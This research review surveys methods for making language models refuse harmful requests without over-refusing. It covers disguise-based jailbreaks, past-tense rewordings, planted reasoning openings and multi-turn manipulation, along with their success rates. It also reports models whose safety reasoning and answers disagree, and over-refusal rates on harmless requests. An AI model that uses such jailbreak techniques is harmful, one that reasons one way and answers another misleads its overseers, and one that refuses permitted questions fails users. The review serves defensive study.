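In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke 13 known attacks down into 21 basic operations that disguise a request, such as replacing words or translating the text. They trained models to read the whole request first and, if something seemed odd, to examine the suspicious parts, name the operations and infer the real aim.

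A model trained on a fixed list may miss anything outside it, so a second stage used reinforcement learning. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for consistent reasoning, plus a bonus for naming an operation that wasn't on the list. The bonus grew with the model's uncertainty but was capped below the main reward.

Pu and colleagues tested four attacks that their list didn't cover. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these succeeded 92% of the time on average with no defence, 25% after the first stage and 4% after both. With ordinary reinforcement learning in place of the bonus, they succeeded 15% of the time. The 4% comes from Qwen's results elsewhere in the paper, because the breakdown by stage seems to give Llama-3.1-8B's results for the complete method. The trained models refused fewer harmless requests than before, and their general helpfulness fell by about a percentage point.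 They took 12% to 18% more time per token, but that figure may not include the time spent writing extra tokens.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks spread over several messages. Before each reply, the model lists any of 11 signs of manipulation, such as a false appeal to authority or a gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for harmless intent and for harmful intent, scores each case from 1 to 10, and uses these scores to derive a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and declines at 4 or 5.

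The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. In the reinforcement learning stage, the penalty for a risk score one point too low was twice the penalty for a score one point too high. Half of the reward depended on whether the model's behaviour fitted the situation, so a good analysis followed by a bad reply would receive a lower reward.

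TRACE reduced the average success rate of seven kinds of attack from 75% to 15%. The two kinds absent from its training data still succeeded about 20% of the time. The next best defence, STAIR, also trains a model to reason about safety. With STAIR, 31% of attacks succeeded, and the model fully answered only 44% of the harmless requests in one collection, compared with 93% for TRACE and for the original model. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't in itself prevent over-refusal. TRACE may have avoided it partly because its training data included sensitive but harmless conversations, and partly because the model considers innocent readings of a request.

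TRACE wrote about 250 tokens of reasoning per message in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks. It was less robust against a persistent attacker who used single messages. One automated attack succeeded within three tries on 12% of requests and within ten tries on 38%, down from 68% and 91%. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the format of the reasoning might try to manipulate it.

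None of these three teams seems to have tested contrastive questions, and their methods might not suit an honest one. The pupil who asks about 2/5 hasn't disguised anything, so a search for disguises would find nothing. TRACE would probably rate the innocent reading as far more plausible, give the question a low risk score and answer it in full, including the 5/6. A limited answer would be ideal, but TRACE gives those only when a conversation seems to be heading towards harm.

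### Does the reasoning produce the safe answer?

A model could write sensible reasoning and give a safe answer without the first causing the second. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, checked whether the two agree. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and had judge models assess the reasoning and the answer separately. Reasoning passed if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used it to refuse or change course, or if the reasoning was safe as a whole. The mismatch rate is

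$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i \neq s_i],$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the reasoning for request $i$ passes, $s_i$ is 1 if the answer is safe, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ.

The researchers also repeated the test with a planted opening, which is text that forces the model to start reasoning towards compliance. The table shows the results on StrongReject, a collection of 313 harmful requests. The DeepSeek models are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason.

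| Model | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | Safety-aware reasoning, planted opening | Safe answers, planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89% | 99% | 52% | 97% |
| DeepSeek Llama3-8B | 50% | 53% | 39% | 50% |
| DeepSeek Qwen3-8B | 91% | 99% | 53% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Qwen2-14B | 66% | 61% | 33% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Without the planted opening, the mismatch rate ranged from 0% for gpt-oss-20b to 26% for DeepSeek Qwen2-14B. A mismatch means only that the reasoning and the answer disagree, in either direction, although Zhou and colleagues call it "deceptive". Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer was more common, but the reverse also occurred. DeepSeek Qwen2-14B showed safety-aware reasoning more often than it gave safe answers, so in at least 5% of cases it must have given a harmful answer after safety-aware reasoning.

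The planted opening is a rough test of whether reasoning affects the safety of the answer. It cut Gemma4-8B's safety-aware reasoning from 89% to 52% but barely changed the share of safe answers, so most of that model's safe answers to these requests evidently didn't depend on good reasoning. The share fell more for DeepSeek Qwen3-8B, which suggests that its safe answers depended partly on its reasoning. StrongReject consists of openly harmful requests, which a model may be able to refuse without reasoning about them. Reasoning could matter more for a comparison, where the harm is less obvious.

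Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatches to training that rewards only the final answer. The reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment does this too, with a reward that depends on whether the model refused correctly. Zhou and colleagues' training method, SARA, also rewards the model for recognising harm while reasoning, and they report that it greatly reduced mismatches while keeping the models helpful.

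## Does adding the missing questions to the training data close the gap?

Adding the missing questions can close the gap, at least for the form of question the new examples cover. Harmful requests in the past tense succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After further training on 394 such questions paired with refusals, the rate fell to 24% or lower. But the model also refused more harmless requests, up to 61% of them in one version. Later studies limited these refusals by training on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. None of these experiments used contrastive questions, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the same training would work for comparisons.

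### Training on questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly split their 100 harmful requests in half. They reworded one half in the past tense, about eight ways per request, and paired each rewording with a one-line refusal. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing the 394 refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the models on the other half of the requests, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing which subjects to refuse.

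To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests from the same public collection, each matched by topic to a harmful request (*JailbreakBench*, 2024). For example, a request for a fake charity plan is paired with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Past-tense success, 20 tries | Same, stricter judge | Over-refusal |
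|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

All four versions were trained on the same refusals, so over-refusal increased because there were fewer ordinary conversations to balance them. Bianchi and colleagues instead added more refusals to a fixed set of ordinary instructions, and over-refusal also rose. The proportion of refusals therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number.

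The 2% version compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had a similar success rate for past-tense questions (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

The harmless requests may not show the full extent of over-refusal. The study doesn't report a separate rate for innocent questions about the past, such as a history student might ask, which the new training seems most likely to make the model refuse.

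### Better judgement or more caution?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them or more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as whether an eyewitness recognises a face, separates these two changes.

Suppose the model gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another curve of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap, so any threshold will lead to some mistakes. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones it refuses. Then

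$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 if the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart. Bias, $c$, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a negative value means the model leans towards refusing.

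Suppose the school's study assistant refuses 84% of the questions that would reveal a quiz answer and 16% of those that wouldn't. Its $d'$ is 2 and its $c$ is 0. The school then tells it to be stricter, and it refuses 98% of the first kind and 50% of the second. It now reveals far fewer answers, but $d'$ is still about 2, so it is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and pupils get no help with half of their harmless questions.

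For the tense experiment, $H$ is 100% minus the attack success rate. Because $z(100\%)$ is infinite, the next table caps $H$ at 99%.

| Refusals in the training data | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26% | 3% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 76% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 99% (capped) | 22% | 3.1 | −0.8 |
| 10% | 98% | 32% | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| 30% | 99% (capped) | 61% | 2.0 | −1.3 |

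The 2% and 5% versions became more willing to refuse, but they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Beyond 5%, the success rate was already so low that it could hardly fall further, while over-refusal kept rising, so a higher proportion of refusals only made the model more cautious.

These values of $d'$ are rough. A request counted as refused only if all 20 rewordings failed to get a harmful answer. This is strict because a model's decisions can vary between attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, and the model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. With one try per request, $d'$ would be higher for the untrained model and the 2% version, but the capped values couldn't rise, so the gain from training would look smaller.

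The test sets were also small and unequal. The trained versions were tested on the 50 held-out requests, so each request counts for 2 percentage points and the margin of error on the 24% is about plus or minus 12 points. The untrained model's figures seem to come from all 100 requests, because they include rates such as 47% that 50 requests can't produce. The two shares also come from different judges. GPT-4 judged whether an answer was harmful, and Llama-3 8B judged whether the model had refused a harmless request. The difference between 3.1 and 2.5 is too small to rely on, but the rise in over-refusal from 22% to 61% is large enough.

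### What system prompts change

The distinction also matters for system prompts, since a developer can add one without training the model. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) calculated $d'$ and $c$ for 13 models under 72 system prompts. Some prompts stressed answering helpfully, others refusing harmful requests, and others asked for clarification or evidence. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and a version that also told the model what to do when in doubt.

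Every model was more likely to refuse under the prompts that stressed refusal than under those that stressed answering, with an average $c$ of 0.30 versus 0.55. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$, from 0.51 for the vague prompts to 0.36 for those with a rule for doubtful cases, but $d'$ stayed at about 2.4 regardless of detail. The kind of prompt had a small effect on $d'$, which was slightly higher for prompts that stressed answering than for those that stressed evidence.

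The differences between models were much larger. Among the ten open models, $d'$ ranged from about 1.0 for a DeepSeek version of Llama to 3.0 for Gemma-4-31B. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the open models, because of the cost. Those results are too uncertain to rank the three.

The safety system prompt in the study of contrastive questions may therefore have worked mainly by making the models more cautious. Only a test on harmless comparisons could show whether it also made them better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

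Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis counts only outright refusals, which is a drawback for questions of this sort. If the study assistant explains the pupil's mistake using 1/4 + 1/5 as an example, without giving the answer, 5/6, it has done what the school wants, but the analysis would record a failure to refuse. The labels are also imperfect. A judge model assigned them without seeing the request, and it agreed with a human rater on 69% of the 105 answers both checked.

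### Requests that differ only where it matters

A training set needs harmless examples as well as refusals, and the choice of harmless examples matters a great deal. The idea of pairing similar requests comes partly from testing. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a computer process became one about killing a person. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both alike and get one wrong.

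Models from 2023 made many such mistakes. Llama-2-70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including 24 of the 25 that put an alarming word in an innocent setting such as a video game. Without the system prompt, it refused 14%. Mistral 7B refused fewer than 1% of the safe questions but also complied with very unsafe ones, and a safety prompt made it refuse more of both. GPT-4 did best, refusing 6% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to certain words.

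In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest how models acquire this habit. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video. Refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too.

To test this, the researchers removed the harmful content from their training requests and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been undone refused 4% of these harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, it refused 71%, and the rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the remainders to be very different from the originals.

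They then used harmless requests of this kind as training data. A model trained with only 248 of them refused far fewer harmless requests than one trained with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Both models started with their safety training removed. The table gives results on JailbreakBench, including the harmless requests used in the tense experiment, with $d'$ calculated as before.

| Model | Harmless examples in training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
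|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before refusal training | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 | 22,000 ordinary | 100% | 96% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Before refusal training | 22% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 22,000 ordinary | 100% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 248 matched | 99% | 75% | 1.7 |

Refusal training with ordinary instructions barely improved the models' ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. After it, Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 1% after training on the matched requests. But training on the matched requests still left a model that refused more than half of the harmless questions on sensitive topics. Xue and colleagues write that the method brought over-refusal below its original level, but their results show it above that level on most of the tests. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases,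 which can miss some refusals and count some answers as refusals.

### Contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of request before refusal training begins. They presented their method, contrastive refinement, in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* at the machine learning conference ICLR. The method is named after a standard machine learning technique and is unrelated to contrastive questions.

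They start from how a single training example affects other requests. When a model learns to refuse a harmful request $x$, its chance of refusing another request $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly the model's responses to the two requests depend on its parameters. If $K$ is large, an adjustment that makes the model refuse one request will also make it more likely to refuse the other. In the models examined, $K$ was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and ordinary refusal training left it high, so refusals spread from one group to the other.

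Contrastive refinement adds a stage before refusal training that reduces this similarity. The researchers trained the model on 250 safe questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests. At a middle layer, this training pulled the activations of requests from the same group together and pushed those from different groups apart, pushing hardest on the pairs with the most similar activations. The later layers were left unchanged. Refusal training then followed as usual, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals.

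The fairest comparison is with a model whose refusal training included the same 250 safe questions. The over-refusal rates below come from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that look harmful, rather than XSTest, because every method except ordinary refusal training could have benefited from seeing XSTest. Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer, whether or not it was a refusal.

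| Model | Training | Safe answers to harmful requests | Over-refusal | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary refusal training | 72% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safe questions added | 77% | 31% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive refinement | 81% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 95% | 66% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe questions added | 95% | 47% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive refinement | 94% | 29% | 2.1 |
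| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 93% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe questions added | 91% | 41% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive refinement | 91% | 15% | 2.4 |

Contrastive refinement improved $d'$ on all three models, while adding the safe questions to the training data helped only one. Evidently, how the models learned from the examples mattered here as well as which examples they had. However, contrastive refinement also used 500 harmful requests that the other versions lacked, which may account for part of the gain.

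The method made the models worse on some tests of general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 5 points on a difficult set of science questions and by 6 points on another test of scientific knowledge. A judge model also chose its answers over those of the ordinarily trained version only 46% of the time. The judge chose Qwen2.5-7B's answers about as often, while that model's accuracy rose by 8 points on the first test and fell by 3 on the second. Lu and colleagues tested only small models.

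### Drawing a line inside a topic

The school forbids giving answers to tonight's quiz but allows other questions about fractions. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a similar policy that some products might need, in which an assistant must refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election.

Qwen3-8B was trained on its own refusals, a technique known as self-distillation. The model received about 40,000 harmful political requests, each with an instruction to refuse, and a guard model checked that it had refused. Training then used the requests and refusals without the instruction. With one attempt per request, the model failed to produce a usable refusal for 20% of the requests. Earlier methods would have discarded these, although they may be the ones the model most needs to learn to refuse.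 Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9% to 85% and cut unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%. However, the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%.

The researchers then generated pairs of requests on the same political subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%. That raises $d'$ from 1.8 to 2.9, so in this case the harmless examples made the model considerably better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, although it also answered more of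 the harmful ones.

For harmless examples, the training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, to limit the side effects of learning to refuse. The source of the answers also seems to matter. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to general harmless questions with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, though unsafe answers rose slightly.

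The evidence covers one topic and mostly one model. The same software generated the training and test pairs from different sets of prompts, and the researchers haven't fully checked the two sets for near-duplicates. Part of what the model learned may therefore be how this software words a harmless request.

### Does a repair carry over to other questions?

The tense experiment shows that refusal can carry over to new subjects when the form of the question stays the same. It doesn't test whether refusal carries over to a new form of question about familiar subjects, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the training data has to include both tenses. Chua and colleagues' results also suggest that refusal carries over unevenly, since extra refusal training protected Llama-3.1-8B against persuasive wording but not against requests disguised as code.

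*PsychoSafe* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained models to refuse in a psychologically informed way and reports that, on XSTest, the training affected only the domain it covered. A system prompt written for the same purpose made a model refuse more of the unsafe questions, but by making it more conservative.

Consistency training aims more directly at carry-over. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers a plain request, then learns to give the same answer when extra text surrounds that request. Another version trains the model to match its activations instead of its answers.

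*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that training can have effects well beyond the training data, for better or worse. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers, which has little to do with harmful requests, and then gave it 179 harmful requests. Training the model to match answers raised its refusal rate from 49% to 87%, while three methods that matched internal activity lowered it to 34–39%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 65%, so about 40% of the gain had nothing to do with consistency. Because all the requests were harmful, the refusal rates also don't show whether the model's judgement improved or it only became more cautious.

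Consistency training would be a poor fit for comparisons because it is meant for cases where both versions of a request should get the same answer. The study assistant would learn to refuse the comparison along with the plain request.

Matched pairs suit comparisons better. The school could pair a question about how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5 with one about how the right answer to 1/4 + 1/5 differs from 2/9. Both are comparisons that involve the same mistake and use the same wording, but only the first concerns tonight's quiz, so the assistant could learn to tell them apart only by recognising what an answer would reveal. The results for politics suggest that a few thousand such pairs might be enough. However, those requests differed in what the user wanted, which may be easier to learn than whether the assistant should withhold a particular fact.

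Even if adding the missing questions worked, it would fix refusals for one form of question at a time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that it is easier to catch harmful answers than to prepare a model for every question that could lead to one.

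## What changes when training judges the answer instead of the question?

The main change is that a model can earn credit for answering part of a request. OpenAI introduced one such method, safe-completion, in August 2025 and uses it in all the GPT-5 models. In the company's tests, models trained this way gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests than refusal-trained models did, and their safe answers were more useful. The method should suit comparisons, since a model can often explain one side in full and the other in general terms. But OpenAI didn't test comparisons separately, and it doesn't appear to have done so since.

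### One set of facts, two verdicts

Yuan and colleagues start from an inconsistency in o3, a model with refusal training. They asked it for the same technical details in two ways. o3 answered in full when the request read like an ordinary calculation, but refused outright when the wording made a harmful purpose slightly more apparent. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 treats the first request as a design problem and checks the second against the policy on dangerous instructions.

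The refusal protected nobody, because anyone could get the details with the other wording. The school's study assistant has the same fault, since a pupil can get 5/6 by asking for a comparison.

GPT-5 instead responded to the first version by declining to give the details, explaining why, directing the user to professional standards and offering help with safe parts of the task. OpenAI chose this single example to illustrate its argument, so it shows the purpose of the new training but provides very little evidence of how well it works.

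### Three ways to respond

The first stage of safe-completion closely follows deliberative alignment, but it gives the model three options instead of only complying or refusing. The model answers directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out working instructions. If it can't safely meet any part of the request, it declines, briefly says why and suggests an alternative.

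OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing, because the old one defined violations by the request. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", which means it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. An answer can do this by giving step-by-step guidance, helping with troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data or suggesting ideas. General information usually doesn't count. A model may therefore describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, but may not explain how to carry one out.

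This threshold suits contrastive questions better than the old policy did. A comparison may not look much like a request for advice on wrongdoing, but the restricted side of the answer has to meet the same standard however the user phrases the question.

The user's intent still matters in one case, when they state a clear wish to do harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Setting the threshold also takes judgement, for example about when an overview of car theft becomes useful to a thief.

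### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The second stage, reinforcement learning, is where the method differs most from refusal training. Two reward models read the request and the final answer. The first gives a safety score, $s$, which is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline violations. The second gives a helpfulness score, $h$, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons for a refusal and offering good alternatives. The reward is

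$$r = h \times s.$$

The next table applies this, with invented scores, to the pupil who asks how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5. The strong hint in the third row turns both fractions in question 4 into sixths, so the pupil only has to add them. The last two columns give the reward for a correct verdict on the request, which depends on whether the trainers labelled the question as permitted or forbidden.

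| The assistant's answer | $h$ | $s$ | $h \times s$ | Verdict reward, "permitted" | Verdict reward, "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the full comparison and reveals 5/6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses flatly | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a strong hint | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the mistake with 1/4 + 1/5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The product is highest for the answer a good tutor would give. The verdict reward can't single out that answer under either label. If the trainers call the question permitted, the assistant earns as much for revealing 5/6 as for teaching with other fractions. If they call it forbidden, the assistant earns full marks for a flat refusal and nothing for teaching. (Real refusal training also includes general rewards for helpfulness, so this contrast is simplified.)

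Multiplying the two scores also makes an answer with a serious violation worthless, however helpful it is. Averaging them would give the full comparison 0.45, and both the strong hint and the flat refusal 0.6.

The model has to produce a good answer before it can earn the reward for one. If it only ever refused flatly or hinted too strongly, it would learn to hint too strongly, because that earns 0.32 and a flat refusal earns 0.2. The first stage of training reduces this risk by giving the model examples of partial answers.

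The bigger risk is a grader that misses the leak. GPT-4, for example, gave GPT-4o's answers to contrastive questions an average harm score of only about 1.5 out of 5. If a harm score of 1 converts to a safety score of 1, and a harm score of 5 to 0, that average becomes about 0.88. If a safety grader gave the full comparison that score, the reward would be 0.79, and training would teach the assistant to reveal 5/6. A grader could also miss the leak in an answer that says only that the right answer is 13/30 larger than 2/5, since the text never mentions 5/6. OpenAI's graders work from a written policy and may do much better than GPT-4, but Yuan and colleagues don't seem to report how accurate they are on mixed answers.

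Occasional grading errors are less of a problem if the model has learned to give useful safe answers, because it then has less to gain from leaking. Suppose the grader misses a share $m$ of the leaks and scores those answers as fully safe. Revealing 5/6 then earns $0.9m$ on average. That beats a flat refusal if the grader misses more than 22% of leaks, but it beats teaching with other fractions only if the grader misses more than 78%.

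### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completion. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These two also differ in design, training data and general ability, so any difference between their results can't be attributed to safe-completion alone.

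Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model first classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. It then judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

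GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also made answers to dual-use prompts safer, but it made little difference on benign or malicious prompts, and it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts may therefore have come mostly from something else that changed between o3 and GPT-5.

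Safe-completion also made the safe answers more helpful. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a full point on the four-point scale for malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts could come from politer and more informative refusals rather than help with the harmful request, because a flat refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety advice scores 2.

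The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful, according to a reasoning model that rated them without seeing the policy. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts. In the controlled pair, both models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

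Some of these severity ratings may be too low because safe-completion encourages answers that surround a sensitive point with warnings and general advice. If the rating model gave lower severity scores to answers that mix harmful and harmless content, as GPT-4 did, it would have understated some failures. Rating the harmful passages alone would show whether this happened.

Human reviewers provided a partial check on the automatic graders. Between three and five people compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written which answer. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe. The table shows the share of answers they rated safe or borderline safe, and how often they found each model's answer more helpful than the other model's.

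| | Refusal training | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the graders that safety and helpfulness both improved. They saw a fairly small gain in safety and a much larger one in helpfulness. They also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many in the production pair. When Yuan and colleagues asked which answer better balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm, the reviewers chose the safe-completion models much more often.

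Their agreement is valuable because OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models on it and built the graders that applied it in the tests. A model trained with one policy-based grader may partly learn what such graders accept, and would then do well with another. The reviewers had no such link to the training. But OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the study, and no outside team seems to have repeated the controlled comparison.

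### Does this cover comparisons?

The experiments don't separately test contrastive questions. Some of the 9,000 ChatGPT prompts may well have been comparisons, but there is no score for those alone.

Still, the dual-use results are relevant. Yuan and colleagues count a request as dual-use if the user's intent is unclear. One of their examples, a request for a historical description that would amount to usable instructions, closely resembles the past-tense questions that GPT-4o answered so often. A request to compare a legitimate business practice with a fraudulent one would presumably be dual-use too, since both an auditor and a fraudster might make it. If GPT-5 handles dual-use requests better in general, it probably handles comparisons better as well.

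It is hard to guess how much better, because the prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and most of the people who wrote them were presumably not trying to get around the model's training. Sachdeva and colleagues designed all their questions to draw out a restricted answer. The ChatGPT prompts are therefore a better guide to accidental disclosure, such as when an honest pupil asks about 2/5, than to what a determined person could extract.

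Safe-completion also doesn't by itself ensure that a model notices harm midway through an answer. Both reward models score the finished answer, so training discourages leaks without identifying where the leak began. A reasoning model can plan its answer first, which should help. But Zhou and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer can leave the reasoning and the answer inconsistent.

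### What developers report now

Developers publish a safety report, or system card, with each major model. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 listed its tests under "disallowed content" and reported how often the answers were "not unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, adopts the language of safe-completion, listing the tests under "Safe Completions" and reporting the safe completion rate. The main measure in both cards counts an answer as a success if it doesn't break the policy. A flat refusal would therefore count as a safe completion, even though the training method was meant to replace flat refusals with something better.

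OpenAI measures helpfulness separately, on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra beat GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both on helpfulness and on handling harmful requests safely. A model that refused everything would score poorly on helpfulness. But because the two scores come from different requests, they don't show whether a model can be safe and helpful in the same answer, as the study assistant needs to be. A test of comparisons would have to check each answer for both, as the training reward does.

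OpenAI makes the prompts in these tests hard by building them around real conversations in which its earlier models gave poor answers, and it tests the model without its usual filters. The scores therefore don't show how often the model fails in everyday use. The card's headings on safety, robustness and alignment include no test of comparisons.

The card does include tests of ambiguous intent, which use conversations about self-harm and violence. Usually, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation and respond in a way that calms the situation. Astra did better than its predecessors on all these tests. But noticing that a person is at risk is a different skill from noticing that an answer will disclose something. The pupil who asks about 2/5 may have no bad intent to detect, however long the conversation continues.

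Another of OpenAI's tests is better suited to contrastive questions. Automated attackers question the model over several messages and adapt to its replies, and graders score each reply by whether it could meaningfully help someone do harm. The model passes only if it doesn't give such help in any attempt. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it. The same scoring would work for comparisons, because it is based on what the model discloses and accounts for repeated attempts.

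Judging the answer has not replaced judging the request. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, the company also adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to attempts to get around their training. For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI seems to want firm refusals as well as careful answers.

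A note in the GPT-5.5 card may help explain why GPT-5.2 gave so many harmful answers in Chu and colleagues' tests, which included translation. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on a test of hateful content, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate forbidden text. Its policies allow such translations, so at least some of GPT-5.2's apparent failures may have been answers that OpenAI allows. The note also shows that OpenAI's graders can mistake permitted answers for violations.

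Google completed its Gemini 4 range in November 2026 with three models released in nine days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a test of contrastive questions on any Gemini model, and OpenAI's results don't show how Google's models would respond.

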